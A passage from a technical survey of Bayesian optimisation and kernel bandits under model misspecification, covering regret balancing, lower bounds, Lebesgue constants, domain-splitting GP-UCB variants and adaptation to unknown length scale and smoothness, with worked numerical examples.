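Bogunovic and Krause use $\lceil 1 + \tfrac12\log_2(T/\gamma_T^2)\rceil$ copies, where copy $i$ has the guess $2^{1-i}/\sqrt{\gamma_T}$. With the reference numbers, $T/\gamma_T^2 = 16$, so there are 3 copies. The table shows how the master divides the rounds among the copies if it drops none of them.

| Guess of $\varepsilon$ | Candidate bound if this copy played all 10,000 rounds | Rounds played under balancing |
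|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10,000 | about 2,760 |
| 0.1 | 7,500 | about 2,850 |
| 0.05 | 5,000 | about 4,400 |

The candidate bound of the copy with guess 0.2 is the number of rounds it has played. This bound always holds, so at least one copy has a valid bound. Guesses below 0.05 would help little. At 0.05, the misspecification term for all 10,000 rounds equals the usual term of 2,500, so a smaller guess could at most halve the bound.

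If the true $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, all three bounds hold. Each copy's bound reaches about 2,760 by the end of the run, for a total of about 8,300, compared with 3,000 for an engineer who knows $\varepsilon$. The formal result is of order $(B\sqrt{\gamma_T} + \gamma_T)\sqrt T + \varepsilon T\sqrt{\gamma_T} + (B\sqrt{\gamma_T} + \gamma_T)^2$. It looks almost as good as the bound for known $\varepsilon$ because the notation omits the number of copies and other logarithmic factors. The test for false bounds is also weak at this scale. By the end, the copy with guess 0.05 has a candidate regret of 0.63 per round, so the master could drop it only if another copy's average reward per round were at least 0.63 higher, when the maximum reward is 1. Balancing becomes useful in much longer runs.

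*Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems* (2020) and *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) had already handled unknown misspecification in linear contextual problems. Both combine copies through a master that treats them as the options in another bandit problem, without assuming that their rewards follow a fixed distribution. Pacchiano and colleagues argue that balancing is easier to interpret and works with any copies that come with a candidate bound.

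### A loss that no algorithm avoids

All these bounds contain a term proportional to $\varepsilon T$, and Bogunovic and Krause prove that no algorithm can avoid such a term. Every algorithm has regret of at least order $\varepsilon T$ on some objective within $\varepsilon$ of the kernel class, even without measurement noise, because the data can be identical whether or not a better input exists. At the reference numbers with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this lower bound is 100, while the misspecification term in the upper bound for EC-GP-UCB is 500. The two differ by a factor of $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$, which Maran and Szepesvári remove for some kernels.

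## How much a small model error is multiplied

At the reference numbers, a model error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ makes a loss of order 0.01 per round unavoidable, but the guarantee for EC-GP-UCB allows 0.05. A straight-line fit shows how a factor of five can arise. Suppose the engineer measures the share of usable parts without noise, getting $a$ at 220 degrees and $b$ at 240, and extends the line through these results to 280 degrees. The prediction there is $3b - 2a$. If the true values lie 0.01 below the best straight-line approximation at 220 degrees and 0.01 above it at 240, the prediction at 280 is 0.05 above that approximation. If the engineer had measured at 180 and 280 degrees instead, every prediction in between would be a weighted average of the two results, and errors of 0.01 could shift it by at most 0.01.

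The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the observations, so errors of at most $\varepsilon$ in the observations shift the prediction at $x$ by at most $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i(x)|$, where $w_i(x)$ are the weights. A model error is therefore multiplied by at most the largest value of $\sum_i |w_i(x)|$ over all inputs $x$.

### The factor √d in linear models

For linear models with $d$ features, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, showed how to choose the measurements so that the sum stays below $\sqrt{2d}$ at every option. They use a theorem that Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 about the best way to spread measurements. Let $\rho(a)$ be the share of measurements at the option with feature vector $a$, and let $G = \sum_a \rho(a)\,aa^\top$. In the prediction for option $b$, the observation at $a$ has the weight $\rho(a)\,b^\top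 G^{-1}a$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\sum_a \rho(a)\,|b^\top G^{-1}a| \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_a \rho(a)\,(b^\top G^{-1}a)^2} \;=\; \sqrt{b^\top G^{-1} b} \;\le\; \sqrt{2d}.$$

By the theorem, the last step can use a choice of $\rho$ that keeps $b^\top G^{-1}b$ below $2d$ for all options and requires measuring only about $4d\log\log d + 16$ of them. The option with the highest prediction is then within $2\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$ of the best. For $d = 500$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the learner measures about 3,670 options and may choose one that is up to 0.65 worse than the best.

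For some sets of features, no learner can do much better without measuring nearly everything. The construction that shows this comes from Du and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, and Lattimore and colleagues adapted it to choosing among options. A $d$-dimensional space contains far more than $d$ directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another. In 500 dimensions, there are 5.9 million vectors of length 1 such that the angle between any two is between 60 and 120 degrees. Suppose each is the feature vector of one option, and one option has the value 0.02 while all others have the value 0. A linear model whose weights are 0.02 times the good option's features predicts 0.02 for that option and between $-0.01$ and $0.01$ for every other. The misspecification level is therefore at most 0.01, whichever option is the good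 one. Measuring any other option returns 0, which reveals nothing about which of the remaining options is good. To guarantee a loss below 0.02, a learner needs about 3 million measurements on average, even without noise.

With $k$ options, the same construction allows the good option to be worth $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/(8\ln k)}$, which gives the factor $\sqrt d$. The logarithm matters at moderate sizes. For 10,000 options, $8\ln k$ is 74, so the good option is worth $2.6\varepsilon$ when $d = 500$ but only $0.6\varepsilon$ when $d = 25$. This proof therefore rules out a loss of only $\varepsilon$ per round for large $d$, but not at the reference numbers. Lattimore and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret of order $\sqrt{dT} + \varepsilon T\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors, and show that only logarithmic improvements are possible when the number of options is comparable to the number of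 rounds.

The lower bound holds only when there are many more options than dimensions and no two options have similar features. Directions drawn at random have a fair chance of forming such a set. The bound also depends on judging the learner at a single option. In the example, predicting 0 everywhere gives a tiny average error over the 5.9 million options. When a learner is judged on options drawn from the same distribution as its data, least squares has a mean squared error of order $d/n + \varepsilon^2$ after $n$ measurements, with no factor of $d$ multiplying $\varepsilon^2$. A small average error does not help an optimiser if the model is wrong at the best option.

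According to Maran and Szepesvári, Dong and Yang (2023) reduced the factor for models that use only a few of the features. In *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2026) look for joint conditions on the problem and the model under which a learner can still find the best option despite large misspecification.

Because of this factor, a richer model may not improve the guarantee. If $\varepsilon_m$ is the error of the best model with $m$ features, the guaranteed loss per round approaches a multiple of $\sqrt m\,\varepsilon_m$, so it goes to zero only if $\varepsilon_m$ falls faster than $1/\sqrt m$. For the function $1 - x^{1/4}$ on the interval from 0 to 1, the best polynomial of degree $m$ has an error of order $1/\sqrt m$, so the guarantee never improves beyond a fixed level. Maran and Szepesvári use $1-\sqrt x$ as their example, which does not work because substituting $x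 = t^2$ turns the problem into approximating $|t|$, and Bernstein showed that the error then falls like $1/m$.

### The Lebesgue constant

The bound $\sqrt{2d}$ is the same for all features. In 2025, Maran and Szepesvári, in *Beyond Least Squares*, asked how large the factor is for given features and a given distribution of measurements. With unlimited data, least squares replaces the objective $f$ by a function $Pf$ in the linear class. The Lebesgue constant of the fitting operator $P$ is the most by which it can enlarge a function's largest absolute value:

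$$\Lambda(P) = \sup_{g \ne 0} \frac{\sup_x |Pg(x)|}{\sup_x |g(x)|}.$$

As before, $f = g + m$, but $g$ is now in the linear class. Least squares reproduces $g$ exactly, so the error of the fit is $Pm - m$, which is at most $(\Lambda + 1)\varepsilon$. Maran and Szepesvári also prove that for some objectives the error is at least about $(\Lambda - 1)\varepsilon$, so neither a sharper analysis nor more data can remove the factor $\Lambda$ for least squares.

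The constant $\Lambda$ varies widely with the choice of features. If the engineer divides the temperature range into cells and predicts the average within each cell, the weights are positive and sum to 1, so $\Lambda = 1$ for any number of cells. For $d$ sines and cosines and evenly spread data, $\Lambda$ grows like $\log d$. For splines and wavelets, whose features are each non-zero on only a small part of the range, $\Lambda$ stays below a bound that does not depend on $d$. For polynomials fitted at $d$ equally spaced points, $\Lambda$ grows exponentially in $d$.

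Ordinary ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients towards zero, does not solve the problem, because a light penalty leaves $\Lambda$ almost unchanged and a heavy one spoils the fit even for objectives inside the class. *Beyond Least Squares* instead adds further features and penalises only those. For polynomials on an interval, doubling the number of features brings the factor down to a constant. Squared loss causes a similar problem when the goal is a small average absolute error. *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (2026) proves that the average absolute error of the best fit under squared loss can exceed the smallest possible error by an arbitrarily large factor.

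### Kernels and data collected in advance

In May 2026, Maran and Szepesvári extended the analysis to kernels, beginning with a learner whose inputs are independent draws from one distribution. Under that distribution a kernel splits into components,

$$k(x,y) = \sum_i \mu_i\,\phi_i(x)\,\phi_i(y),$$

where the eigenfunctions $\phi_i$ are orthogonal to one another and the eigenvalues $\mu_i$ give the strength of each component. With plenty of data, the posterior mean retains a share $h_i = \mu_i/(\tau + \mu_i)$ of component $i$ of the objective, where $\tau = \lambda/n$. Components with eigenvalues far above $\tau$ survive almost intact, and those far below it nearly vanish. The effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i h_i$ is roughly the number of survivors. Apart from terms for the noise and for the norm of $g$, the error of the prediction is then at most about $(\Lambda + 1)\varepsilon$.

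The Lebesgue constant $\Lambda$ of this operator is the average of $|G(x,y)|$ over $y$, maximised over $x$, where $G(x,y) = \sum_i h_i\phi_i(x)\phi_i(y)$ is the weight of an observation at $y$ in the prediction at $x$. If the eigenfunctions never exceed 1 in absolute value, the average of $G^2$ over $y$ is at most $\sum_i h_i^2 \le d_{\text{eff}}$, so $\Lambda \le \sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$ for every such kernel. With an effective dimension of 25, this bound is 5.

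Whether the true value is near 5 depends on where the weight falls. A model error does little damage when nearby observations carry most of the weight. If the prediction at $x$ is the average over one of 25 equal cells, then $G$ is 25 on that cell and 0 elsewhere. The average of $G^2$ is $625/25 = 25$, whose square root is 5, but the average of $|G|$ is 1. If $G$ instead alternates irregularly between 5 and $-5$ over the whole domain, the average of $G^2$ is again 25, but the average of $|G|$ is 5.

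Maran and Szepesvári prove a logarithmic bound for a family of one-dimensional kernels. The eigenfunctions must be sines and cosines, or behave similarly, and the eigenvalues must not increase with frequency. If the fit retained the first $i$ frequencies in full and dropped the rest, its Lebesgue constant would be of order $\log i$, by a classical result on Fourier series. With non-increasing eigenvalues, the shares $h_i$ fall gradually from at most 1 to 0, so the actual fit is a mixture of such sharp cut-offs. This gives

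$$\Lambda \lesssim \log(e + \kappa/\tau),$$

where $\kappa \ge 1$ is an upper limit on the kernel's values and $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor.

With $\kappa = \lambda = 1$ and 10,000 measurements, the logarithm is 9.2, which is worse than the 5 from the general bound. The proof contains a better bound for kernels whose eigenvalues fall like a power of $i$. It is of the order of the logarithm of the number of surviving components, or 3.2 for 25 components. In several dimensions, the advantage appears only with many more measurements. For a product of such kernels, one per coordinate, the bound in $m$ dimensions is of order $\log^{2m-1}(e + \kappa^m/\tau)$. In two dimensions, with the same settings, this is $9.2^3 \approx 780$, so the square-root bound is far more useful at this sample size.

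The eigenvalues of some kernels rise and fall with frequency. Examples are Wendland kernels, which are zero beyond a certain distance, and spectral mixture kernels, which can favour several separate bands of frequencies. If the eigenvalue at position $i$ is at most a constant times $i^{-p}$ for some $p > 0$, the learner can replace each eigenvalue with the largest one at that position or later. The new eigenvalues never increase with $i$ and obey the same limit, and no function's norm goes up, so the learner can keep the norm bound $B$ and use the logarithmic result.

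Without that limit, the square root can be the true rate. Maran and Szepesvári construct a kernel whose eigenvalues can be non-zero only at positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 7 and 8, 15 and 16 and so on, next to the powers of 2. A coin toss decides whether each of these is zero. At most 24 of the first 4,096 components are present, so the effective dimension is small, but the components combine into a weight function that spreads over the whole domain with irregular signs. For some outcomes of the coin tosses, $\Lambda$ is at least a constant times $\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$ for a sequence of values of $\tau$ that goes to zero. The repair fails here because filling the gaps would increase the number of components from 24 to about 4,096. Maran and Szepesvári also prove that no other kernel with the same eigenfunctions has much smoother eigenvalues while keeping both the norms and the effective dimension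 under control.

Many common kernels, in their usual form, do not meet the requirement on the eigenfunctions. On a bounded interval, the eigenfunctions of squared-exponential, Matérn, Wendland and spectral mixture kernels are generally not sines and cosines. Maran and Szepesvári suggest making such a kernel periodic by adding shifted copies of it. For the engineer's squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of 20 degrees, a period of 200 degrees changes the kernel between 180 and 280 degrees by less than 0.00001. But the eigenfunctions become sines and cosines only if the data are spread evenly over the full period, which is twice the machine's range. With a period of 100 degrees, the engineer could spread the measurements evenly, but the model would then force the share of usable parts to be the same at 180 and 280 degrees.

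### Splitting the domain when the learner chooses the inputs

A learner who picks each input in turn soon concentrates on a few promising places, so there is no fixed distribution for which to compute a Lebesgue constant. The cell example suggests another route, which is to predict each value from nearby measurements only. Janz, Burt and González had introduced an algorithm of this kind, π-GP-UCB, in 2020, to get better regret bounds for Matérn kernels without any model error. Maran and Szepesvári changed its confidence width and its splitting rule. Their version works as follows:

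1. Scale every coordinate to run from $-1$ to 1, and start with the whole domain as one region.
2. Fit a separate Gaussian process to the measurements in each region.
3. Over all regions $A$ and all inputs $x$ in them, find the highest value of $\hat\mu_A(x) + \beta_A\sigma_A(x)$ and measure there.
4. If the region that contains this input has sides of length $\rho$ and now holds at least $\rho^{-b}$ measurements, halve it along each of its $m$ coordinates. Each of the $2^m$ parts gets its own model, fitted to the measurements that fall inside it.

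The width for a region with $N_A$ measurements is

$$\beta_A = \frac{s}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{bm\log(4t/\delta) + 1 + \gamma_{N_A}} + B + \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{N_A}{\lambda}}.$$

The last term has the same form as the allowance in EC-GP-UCB, but with the region's own count in place of the total number of rounds.

For a Matérn kernel, the theorem uses $b = 2\nu$, which is 5 when $\nu = 5/2$. The engineer's range of 100 degrees corresponds to a length of 2, so a region of 25 degrees has $\rho = 1/2$ and splits at 32 measurements. A region of 12.5 degrees splits at 1,024 measurements. A region of 6.25 degrees would need 32,768, which is more than the 10,000 rounds of the reference problem. The rule of Janz and colleagues, $b = (m+2\nu)/(m+1)$, gives $b = 3$ here and would split the 12.5-degree region at 64 measurements.

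The splitting rule keeps the information gain within each region small. On a small enough region, a function from a Matérn class is nearly a polynomial of low degree, so there is little to learn about it. The theorem's corresponding condition is that the $i$-th eigenvalue on a cube of side $\rho$ is at most a constant times $\rho^\alpha i^{-p}$. The information gain from $N_A$ measurements is then at most of order $(N_A\rho^\alpha)^{1/p}$, up to logarithmic factors. With $b = \alpha$, a region splits once it holds $\rho^{-\alpha}$ measurements, so $N_A\rho^\alpha$ stays at or below about 1. The error multiplier is still the square root of an information gain, but the gain is now for a single region and grows only logarithmically.

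The regret bound follows from adding up the regions. Set $B$, $s$ and $\lambda$ to 1 and leave out constants and logarithms. As with GP-UCB, the loss in a round is at most $2\beta_A\sigma_A(x_t)$, plus $2\varepsilon$ for the gap between $f$ and $g$. Within one region, the sum of the variances is at most a multiple of the region's information gain, which is now about 1. The sum of the squared terms $\beta_A^2\sigma_A^2(x_t)$ in a region is therefore of order $\beta_A^2$, or $1 + \varepsilon^2N_A$. Over $M$ regions this adds up to $M + \varepsilon^2T$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

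$$R_T \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{T(M + \varepsilon^2T)} + \varepsilon T \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{TM} + \varepsilon T.$$

A region must fill up before it splits, so $M$ is at most of order $T^{m/(m+\alpha)}$. For Matérn kernels $\alpha = 2\nu$, and $\gamma_T$ grows at the same rate, so the bound is of order $\sqrt{\gamma_TT} + \varepsilon T$. The complexity of the kernel class now affects the bound through the number of regions, which multiplies the noise term but not the model-error term.

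At the reference numbers, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the misspecification term falls from 500 to 100 and the usual term from 2,500 to 500. For a Matérn kernel in two dimensions with $\nu = 5/2$, the usual term grows like $T^{9/14}$, the best possible exponent, compared with $T^{11/14}$ for $\gamma_T\sqrt T$. At 10,000 rounds the two terms add up to about 470, compared with about 1,760 for the EC-GP-UCB bound. The difference is greatest for rough functions in many dimensions, where $\gamma_T$ grows almost as fast as $T$ and the EC-GP-UCB bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about $1/\sqrt T$.

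These figures leave out logarithmic factors, which are large in this proof. The misspecification term in its last line is $\varepsilon T(\log T)^{3/2}$. At 10,000 rounds the logarithmic factor is 28, so the term is 2,800 instead of 100. The corresponding term for EC-GP-UCB, with its constants included, was 1,730. For the two-dimensional Matérn kernel, $(\log T)^{3/2}$ exceeds $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ until $T$ reaches about $4\times10^{16}$. The usual term also has a factor of $3^m\log T$, or 83 in two dimensions, which raises it from 373 to about 31,000. The theorem therefore improves the growth rate but doesn't give an informative bound for an experiment of this length. The algorithm may do much better than the bound, but Maran and Szepesvári report no experiments.

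The result is consistent with the lower bound for linear models because it relies on a property that the hard linear problem lacks. Any two of the 5.9 million feature vectors in that problem are at least a distance of 1 apart, so dividing the space into smaller regions would leave each option without neighbours to learn from. The eigenvalue condition rules out such problems. The theorem also requires the eigenfunctions on every sub-cube to stay below a common constant. Matérn kernels satisfy both conditions. Maran and Szepesvári leave open what the weakest sufficient conditions are.

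The learner also needs the values of $\varepsilon$, which appears in the width, and $\alpha$, which sets the splitting rule. For a Matérn kernel, $\alpha$ depends on the smoothness $\nu$. Phased GP Uncertainty Sampling does not require $\varepsilon$, but its guarantee includes the factor $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$.

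## Wrong kernel settings: length scale, smoothness and norm bound

All the guarantees so far take the kernel and the norm bound $B$ as given. In practice an engineer picks a kernel family, such as the squared-exponential, and guesses its settings or estimates them from the measurements. If the settings are wrong, the objective may lie outside the assumed class. The engineer could treat the gap as a misspecification level $\varepsilon$, but the guarantee would then include a loss proportional to $\varepsilon T$. If the objective belongs to the same family with a shorter length scale or a larger $B$, switching to those settings closes the gap and avoids this loss, but it is hard to know when to switch.

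### How wrong settings break the confidence statement

A norm bound $B$ that is too small makes the confidence interval too narrow. Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, shows that without noise the prediction at $x$ is wrong by at most $\|f\|_k\,\sigma(x)$, and that some function reaches this limit. If $B$ is less than $\|f\|_k$, an interval of $\pm B\sigma(x)$ around the prediction can therefore miss $f(x)$.

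Suppose the engineer records each share of usable parts as a difference from 0.80, sets $B = 0.05$ and measures without noise. Far from all measurements the prediction is 0 and $\sigma$ is 1, so the upper confidence bound there is a share of 0.85. Once GP-UCB has found a temperature with a share of 0.86, it does not sample the unexplored parts of the range, even if one of them has a peak of 0.95. Here the engineer can detect the mistake from the data, because a function with a norm of 0.05 cannot differ from 0.80 by 0.06. But no data can prove that $B$ is large enough, because, as Bull notes, a function can appear to have a tiny norm and still have a spike where nobody has measured.

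A length scale that is too long makes $\sigma$ too small. If the engineer has measured at 220 and 240 degrees without noise, a length scale of 20 degrees gives $\sigma = 0.17$ at 230 degrees. A length scale of 5 degrees gives 0.98, because measurements 10 degrees away then provide almost no information about the value at 230.

A larger $B$ cannot always make up for this. Consider a peak of the form $h\exp(-(x-231)^2/2w^2)$. Under a squared-exponential kernel with length scale $\ell$, its norm is

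$$h\,\sqrt{\frac{w^2}{\ell\sqrt{2w^2-\ell^2}}}\qquad\text{if } \ell < \sqrt2\,w,$$

and infinite otherwise. For a peak with $w = 10$ degrees the limit is 14.1 degrees. At $\ell = 14$ the norm is $1.9h$, and at $\ell = 20$ no value of $B$ is large enough. Matérn kernels are more forgiving. Bull shows that for these kernels, making the length scale $t$ times longer multiplies the norm by at most a constant times $t^\nu$, so a large enough $B$ always compensates.

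### Estimating the settings from the same measurements

Practitioners usually choose the settings by maximum likelihood, which picks those that make the observed data most probable under the model. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019), in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*, explain why this can fail. If the kernel depends only on the distance between inputs, a random draw from the Gaussian process varies at about the same rate everywhere, so under the model, data from one region are enough to estimate the length scale for the whole domain. A fixed function in the RKHS can vary much faster in some regions than in others. Their example is a nearly straight line with one bump, which contains the maximum. Fitting to data from the straight part gives a long length scale, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow, and GP-UCB settles on a local optimum.

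In one experiment, a method that averaged over many plausible length scales by sampling still missed the maximum. It overestimated the length scales by a factor of about two, even though its prior favoured short ones.

Bull had already proved that such a failure can be permanent. His theorem concerns expected improvement, which measures at the point where the model predicts the largest average gain over the best value so far. The theorem assumes that the measurements are noise-free, the kernel has finite smoothness, and the learner estimates the process's overall variance and, within fixed limits, its length scales. For any norm limit, the class contains a function on which, with probability as close to 1 as one likes, the algorithm never comes within some fixed distance of the optimum.

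The estimated variance causes the failure. Its maximum-likelihood value is $\hat R_n^2/n$, where $\hat R_n$ is, up to a constant shift, the smallest norm of any function that fits all $n$ measurements. For a random draw from the process, $\hat R_n^2$ grows in proportion to $n$, so the estimate converges. For a fixed function in the RKHS, $\hat R_n$ never exceeds the function's norm, so the estimate goes to zero. The estimated standard deviation is used as $B$, and after 100 measurements it is at most a tenth of the norm. As a result, a constant in Bull's convergence bound grows exponentially, reaching about $10^{25}$ after those 100 measurements.

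Restated for maximisation, the counterexample is a function that equals 0 on one part of the domain and $-1$ on a plateau elsewhere, with a narrow peak of height 1 inside the plateau. As the estimated variance shrinks, the plateau seems very unlikely to contain a better value, and the algorithm stops measuring there after finitely many rounds. The peak can lie where none of those measurements fell. Such a function is easy to imagine but has probability zero under the model, because random draws from the model are not constant on any interval.

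Bull offers two remedies. One is to use $\hat R_n^2$ as the variance, without dividing by $n$. This restores convergence, although the rate no longer holds uniformly over the class. The other is to choose a fixed share of the inputs at random, which gives a nearly optimal rate for simple regret even with maximum-likelihood settings. However, random choices add a lot to cumulative regret. If one round in ten is random and a random temperature has an average regret of 0.3, the random rounds add 300 over 10,000 rounds, and this total grows in proportion to $T$.

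### Enlarging the class over time

A learner who cannot trust the estimates can keep shortening the length scale, so that the class eventually contains the objective. Wang and de Freitas (2014), in *Theoretical Analysis of Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Gaussian Process Hyper-Parameters*, studied a version of this that needs a known lower limit on the length scale. Their regret bound depends on the information gain at that limit, so it is no better than the bound for using the shortest length scale from the start. The algorithm of Berkenkamp and colleagues, A-GP-UCB (for "adaptive"), needs no such limit. It starts with guesses $\theta_0$ for the length scale and $B_0$ for the norm bound, and in round $t$ it runs GP-UCB with

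$$\theta_t = \frac{\theta_0}{g(t)}, \qquad B_t = b(t)\,g(t)^d\,B_0,$$

where $g$ and $b$ are increasing functions that the user chooses and $d$ is the dimension.

The norm bound has to rise with $g$ because the same function has a different norm under each length scale. The squared norm is an integral over frequencies of the function's power divided by the kernel's spectrum. Shortening the length scale spreads the spectrum over higher frequencies and lowers it elsewhere, by a factor of at most $\theta/\theta'$ per dimension. Bull derives from this that

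$$\|f\|_{\theta'}^2 \le \left(\frac{\theta}{\theta'}\right)^{d}\|f\|_\theta^2 \qquad\text{for } \theta' \le \theta.$$

In two dimensions, halving the length scale multiplies the squared norm by at most 4 and the norm by at most 2. The factor $g^d$ in A-GP-UCB would multiply the norm bound $B$ by 4, which is safe but more than necessary.

Until the class contains the objective, the learner may incur the maximum possible regret in every round. After that, the usual GP-UCB regret bound applies, but with the information gain and norm bound of a class that keeps growing. For the squared-exponential kernel, $\gamma_T$ grows by a factor of up to $g^d$. Regret is sublinear if $g$ and $b$ grow without limit but slowly enough, for example as $\log t$.

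Whether the bound is useful at 10,000 rounds depends on $g$. Suppose the correct length scale is 20 degrees, with $\gamma_T = 25$, and the engineer starts at 40 degrees with $g(t) = \max(1, \ln t)$. The class contains the objective after 8 rounds. By round 10,000, however, the length scale has shrunk to 4.3 degrees, 4.6 times too short. This raises $\gamma_T\sqrt T$ from 2,500 to 11,500, which makes the bound uninformative even without the norm term.

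Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore suggest a less mechanical rule, in which the user specifies how much total regret is acceptable, for example $t^{0.9}$, which is about 4,000 after 10,000 rounds. The algorithm enlarges the class only when its estimated regret falls below that curve. They also combine the rule with ordinary estimation, using the estimated length scale unless it exceeds $\theta_0/g(t)$.

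In one experiment, the objective had a norm of 4, and GP-UCB was given the correct length scale but a norm bound of 0.25. It failed to converge. A-GP-UCB started with the same norm bound and a length scale ten times too long, and it found inputs close to the optimum. Its cumulative regret was higher than that of GP-UCB with correct settings. In another experiment, which tuned four settings of a logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, all methods quickly found good values, including the one that relied on estimation alone. Estimation can work well in practice, and the enlarged class protects against cases where it does not.

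### Keeping the longer length scales in play

A-GP-UCB never returns to a longer length scale, even if shorter ones have revealed nothing new. Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne (2024), in *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters*, keep the longer ones available through regret balancing, the scheme of Pacchiano and colleagues for choosing among copies of an algorithm. Each copy in their LB-GP-UCB (for "length scale balancing") runs GP-UCB with a different length scale:

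1. Start with the single length scale $\theta_0$.
2. In each round, pick the length scale whose candidate regret bound is lowest, given how often it has had a turn, and measure where its upper confidence bound is highest.
3. Add the measurement to a data set that all copies share.
4. Drop any length scale whose average reward is too low for its candidate bound to be true.
5. From time to time, add the next shorter length scale from the list $\theta_0e^{-1/d}, \theta_0e^{-2/d}, \dots$, at a pace set by $g(t)$.

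Neighbouring length scales in the list differ by a factor of $e^{1/d}$, so their information gains differ by a factor of $e$ in any dimension. One of them is therefore close enough to the best length scale that using it increases the regret by at most a constant factor. After $T$ rounds, the list has only about $d\ln g(T)$ entries.

The regret bound is larger than that of GP-UCB with the best settings by a factor of order $d\ln g(T)$, whereas for A-GP-UCB the factor is $g(T)^d$. With $g(T) = 100$ in two dimensions, these factors are about 9 and 10,000. If the norm bound is also unknown, they become $d\ln g(T)\ln b(T)$ and $b(T)g(T)^d$.

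This comparison treats the initial error as a constant. The full theorem multiplies the regret by

$$\left(\frac{\theta_0}{\theta^*}\right)^{d} d\,\ln\frac{\theta_0}{\theta^*} + d\ln g(T),$$

where $\theta^*$ is the best length scale. The first term arises because copies with a length scale that is too long have low candidate bounds and so get more turns. In one dimension, a copy whose length scale is twice too long gets about four times as many. The table applies both theorems to the reference problem in one dimension, with a correct length scale of 20 degrees, and leaves out the term for the norm. With the correct length scale known, the bound is 2,500.

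| Growth function $g(t)$ | Starting length scale | A-GP-UCB | LB-GP-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ln t$ | 40 degrees | 11,500 | 9,400 |
| $\ln t$ | 160 degrees | 5,900 | 49,000 |
| $\sqrt t$ | 40 degrees | 125,000 | 15,600 |
| $\sqrt t$ | 160 degrees | 31,300 | 55,200 |

The newer bound depends far less on $g$, which the user has to guess, but much more on the starting length scale. Only two of the eight entries are below 10,000. The logarithmic improvement therefore applies to long runs that start with a reasonable length scale.

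The experiments give a better picture of short runs. Ziomek and colleagues used $g(t) = \sqrt t$ with a minimum value and took the starting length scale from a maximum-likelihood fit to the initial data, usually 10 points. On two materials-design problems with four and five inputs, both maximum likelihood and sampling got stuck at poor solutions. A-GP-UCB did well on one and poorly on the other, while LB-GP-UCB did well on both. On a five-dimensional test function, LB-GP-UCB chose similar length scales whether $g$ grew like $t^{0.25}$, $t^{0.5}$ or $t^{0.75}$, but A-GP-UCB was very sensitive to the growth rate. These problems all have sharp local features, which are hard for maximum likelihood, so the results do not show how much performance LB-GP-UCB would lose on easier ones.

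The theorem assumes one length scale for all inputs and a known noise level. The noise assumption is hard to remove because large differences between nearby measurements can come from either a short length scale or strong noise.

### Unknown smoothness

The smoothness parameter $\nu$ of a Matérn kernel is harder to adapt to. A wrong length scale changes the regret bound by a factor that does not depend on $T$, but $\nu$ changes the exponent of $T$. Liu and Singh (2023), in *Adaptation to Misspecified Kernel Regularity in Kernelised Bandits*, prove that no algorithm can have the best possible rate of cumulative regret for two different values of $\nu$ at once. In one dimension, if an algorithm has expected regret of at most $\tilde R$ on every function in the smoother class, then on some function in the rougher class, with smoothness $\nu_1$, its expected regret is at least of order

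$$T\,\tilde R^{-\nu_1/(\nu_1+1)}.$$

The lower an algorithm's regret on smooth functions, the higher its regret must be on some rough function. The proof covers values of the smoothness parameter $\nu$ for which $\nu + 1/2$ is a whole number, such as 1/2, 3/2 and 5/2.

The argument is that a learner with low regret on smooth functions explores too little to reliably detect the narrow peaks that rougher functions can have. Suppose the smoother class has $\nu = 5/2$, for which the best rate at 10,000 rounds is 215, and the rougher class has $\nu_1 = 1/2$. Suppose also that the objective is smooth and every measurement away from its peak adds about 0.17 to the regret. A learner with a regret of 215 can make only about 1,290 such measurements. If the rest of the range is divided into 36 cells, some cell gets at most 36 of them. With noise of standard deviation 1, the average of 36 measurements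 has a standard error of 0.17. The rougher class contains functions with an extra peak that fits into one cell and rises 0.17 above the known one. The learner cannot reliably tell whether the least-explored cell contains such a peak, and missing it adds $0.17 \times 10{,}000$, or about 1,670, to the regret. A learner who knew that $\nu$ was 1/2 would explore more and could keep the regret to about 1,000.

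The conflict exists only for cumulative regret. Simple regret does not penalise exploration, and Liu and Singh note that a learner judged by it can adapt to unknown smoothness at the best rate.

They also examine existing methods. CORRAL and regret balancing both use a master algorithm to choose among copies of an algorithm with different settings. The user chooses one value of $\nu$ for which CORRAL should be optimal, and its regret remains sublinear for every other value among the copies. CORRAL matches the lower bound for pairs with one value below the chosen one and the other equal to or above it. Regret balancing doesn't require this choice, but its rates are worse. The table gives the rates at 10,000 rounds, omitting constants and logarithms.

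| True $\nu$ | Best rate if $\nu$ is known | CORRAL, optimal for $\nu = 5/2$ | Regret balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/2 | 215 | 215 | 408 |
| 3/2 | 316 | 398 | 750 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,670 | 3,160 |

Regret balancing handles unknown length scales better than unknown smoothness because the ratio between the copies' candidate bounds stays fixed as $T$ grows. With different values of $\nu$, that ratio keeps growing, and copies with false bounds get an ever larger share of the turns. For an engineer who is unsure whether $\nu$ is 3/2 or 5/2, adapting with CORRAL adds little regret at this $T$. An ordinary algorithm set to $\nu = 5/2$ has no guarantee of sublinear regret if the true function is rougher.

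### A wrong prior when the objective is random

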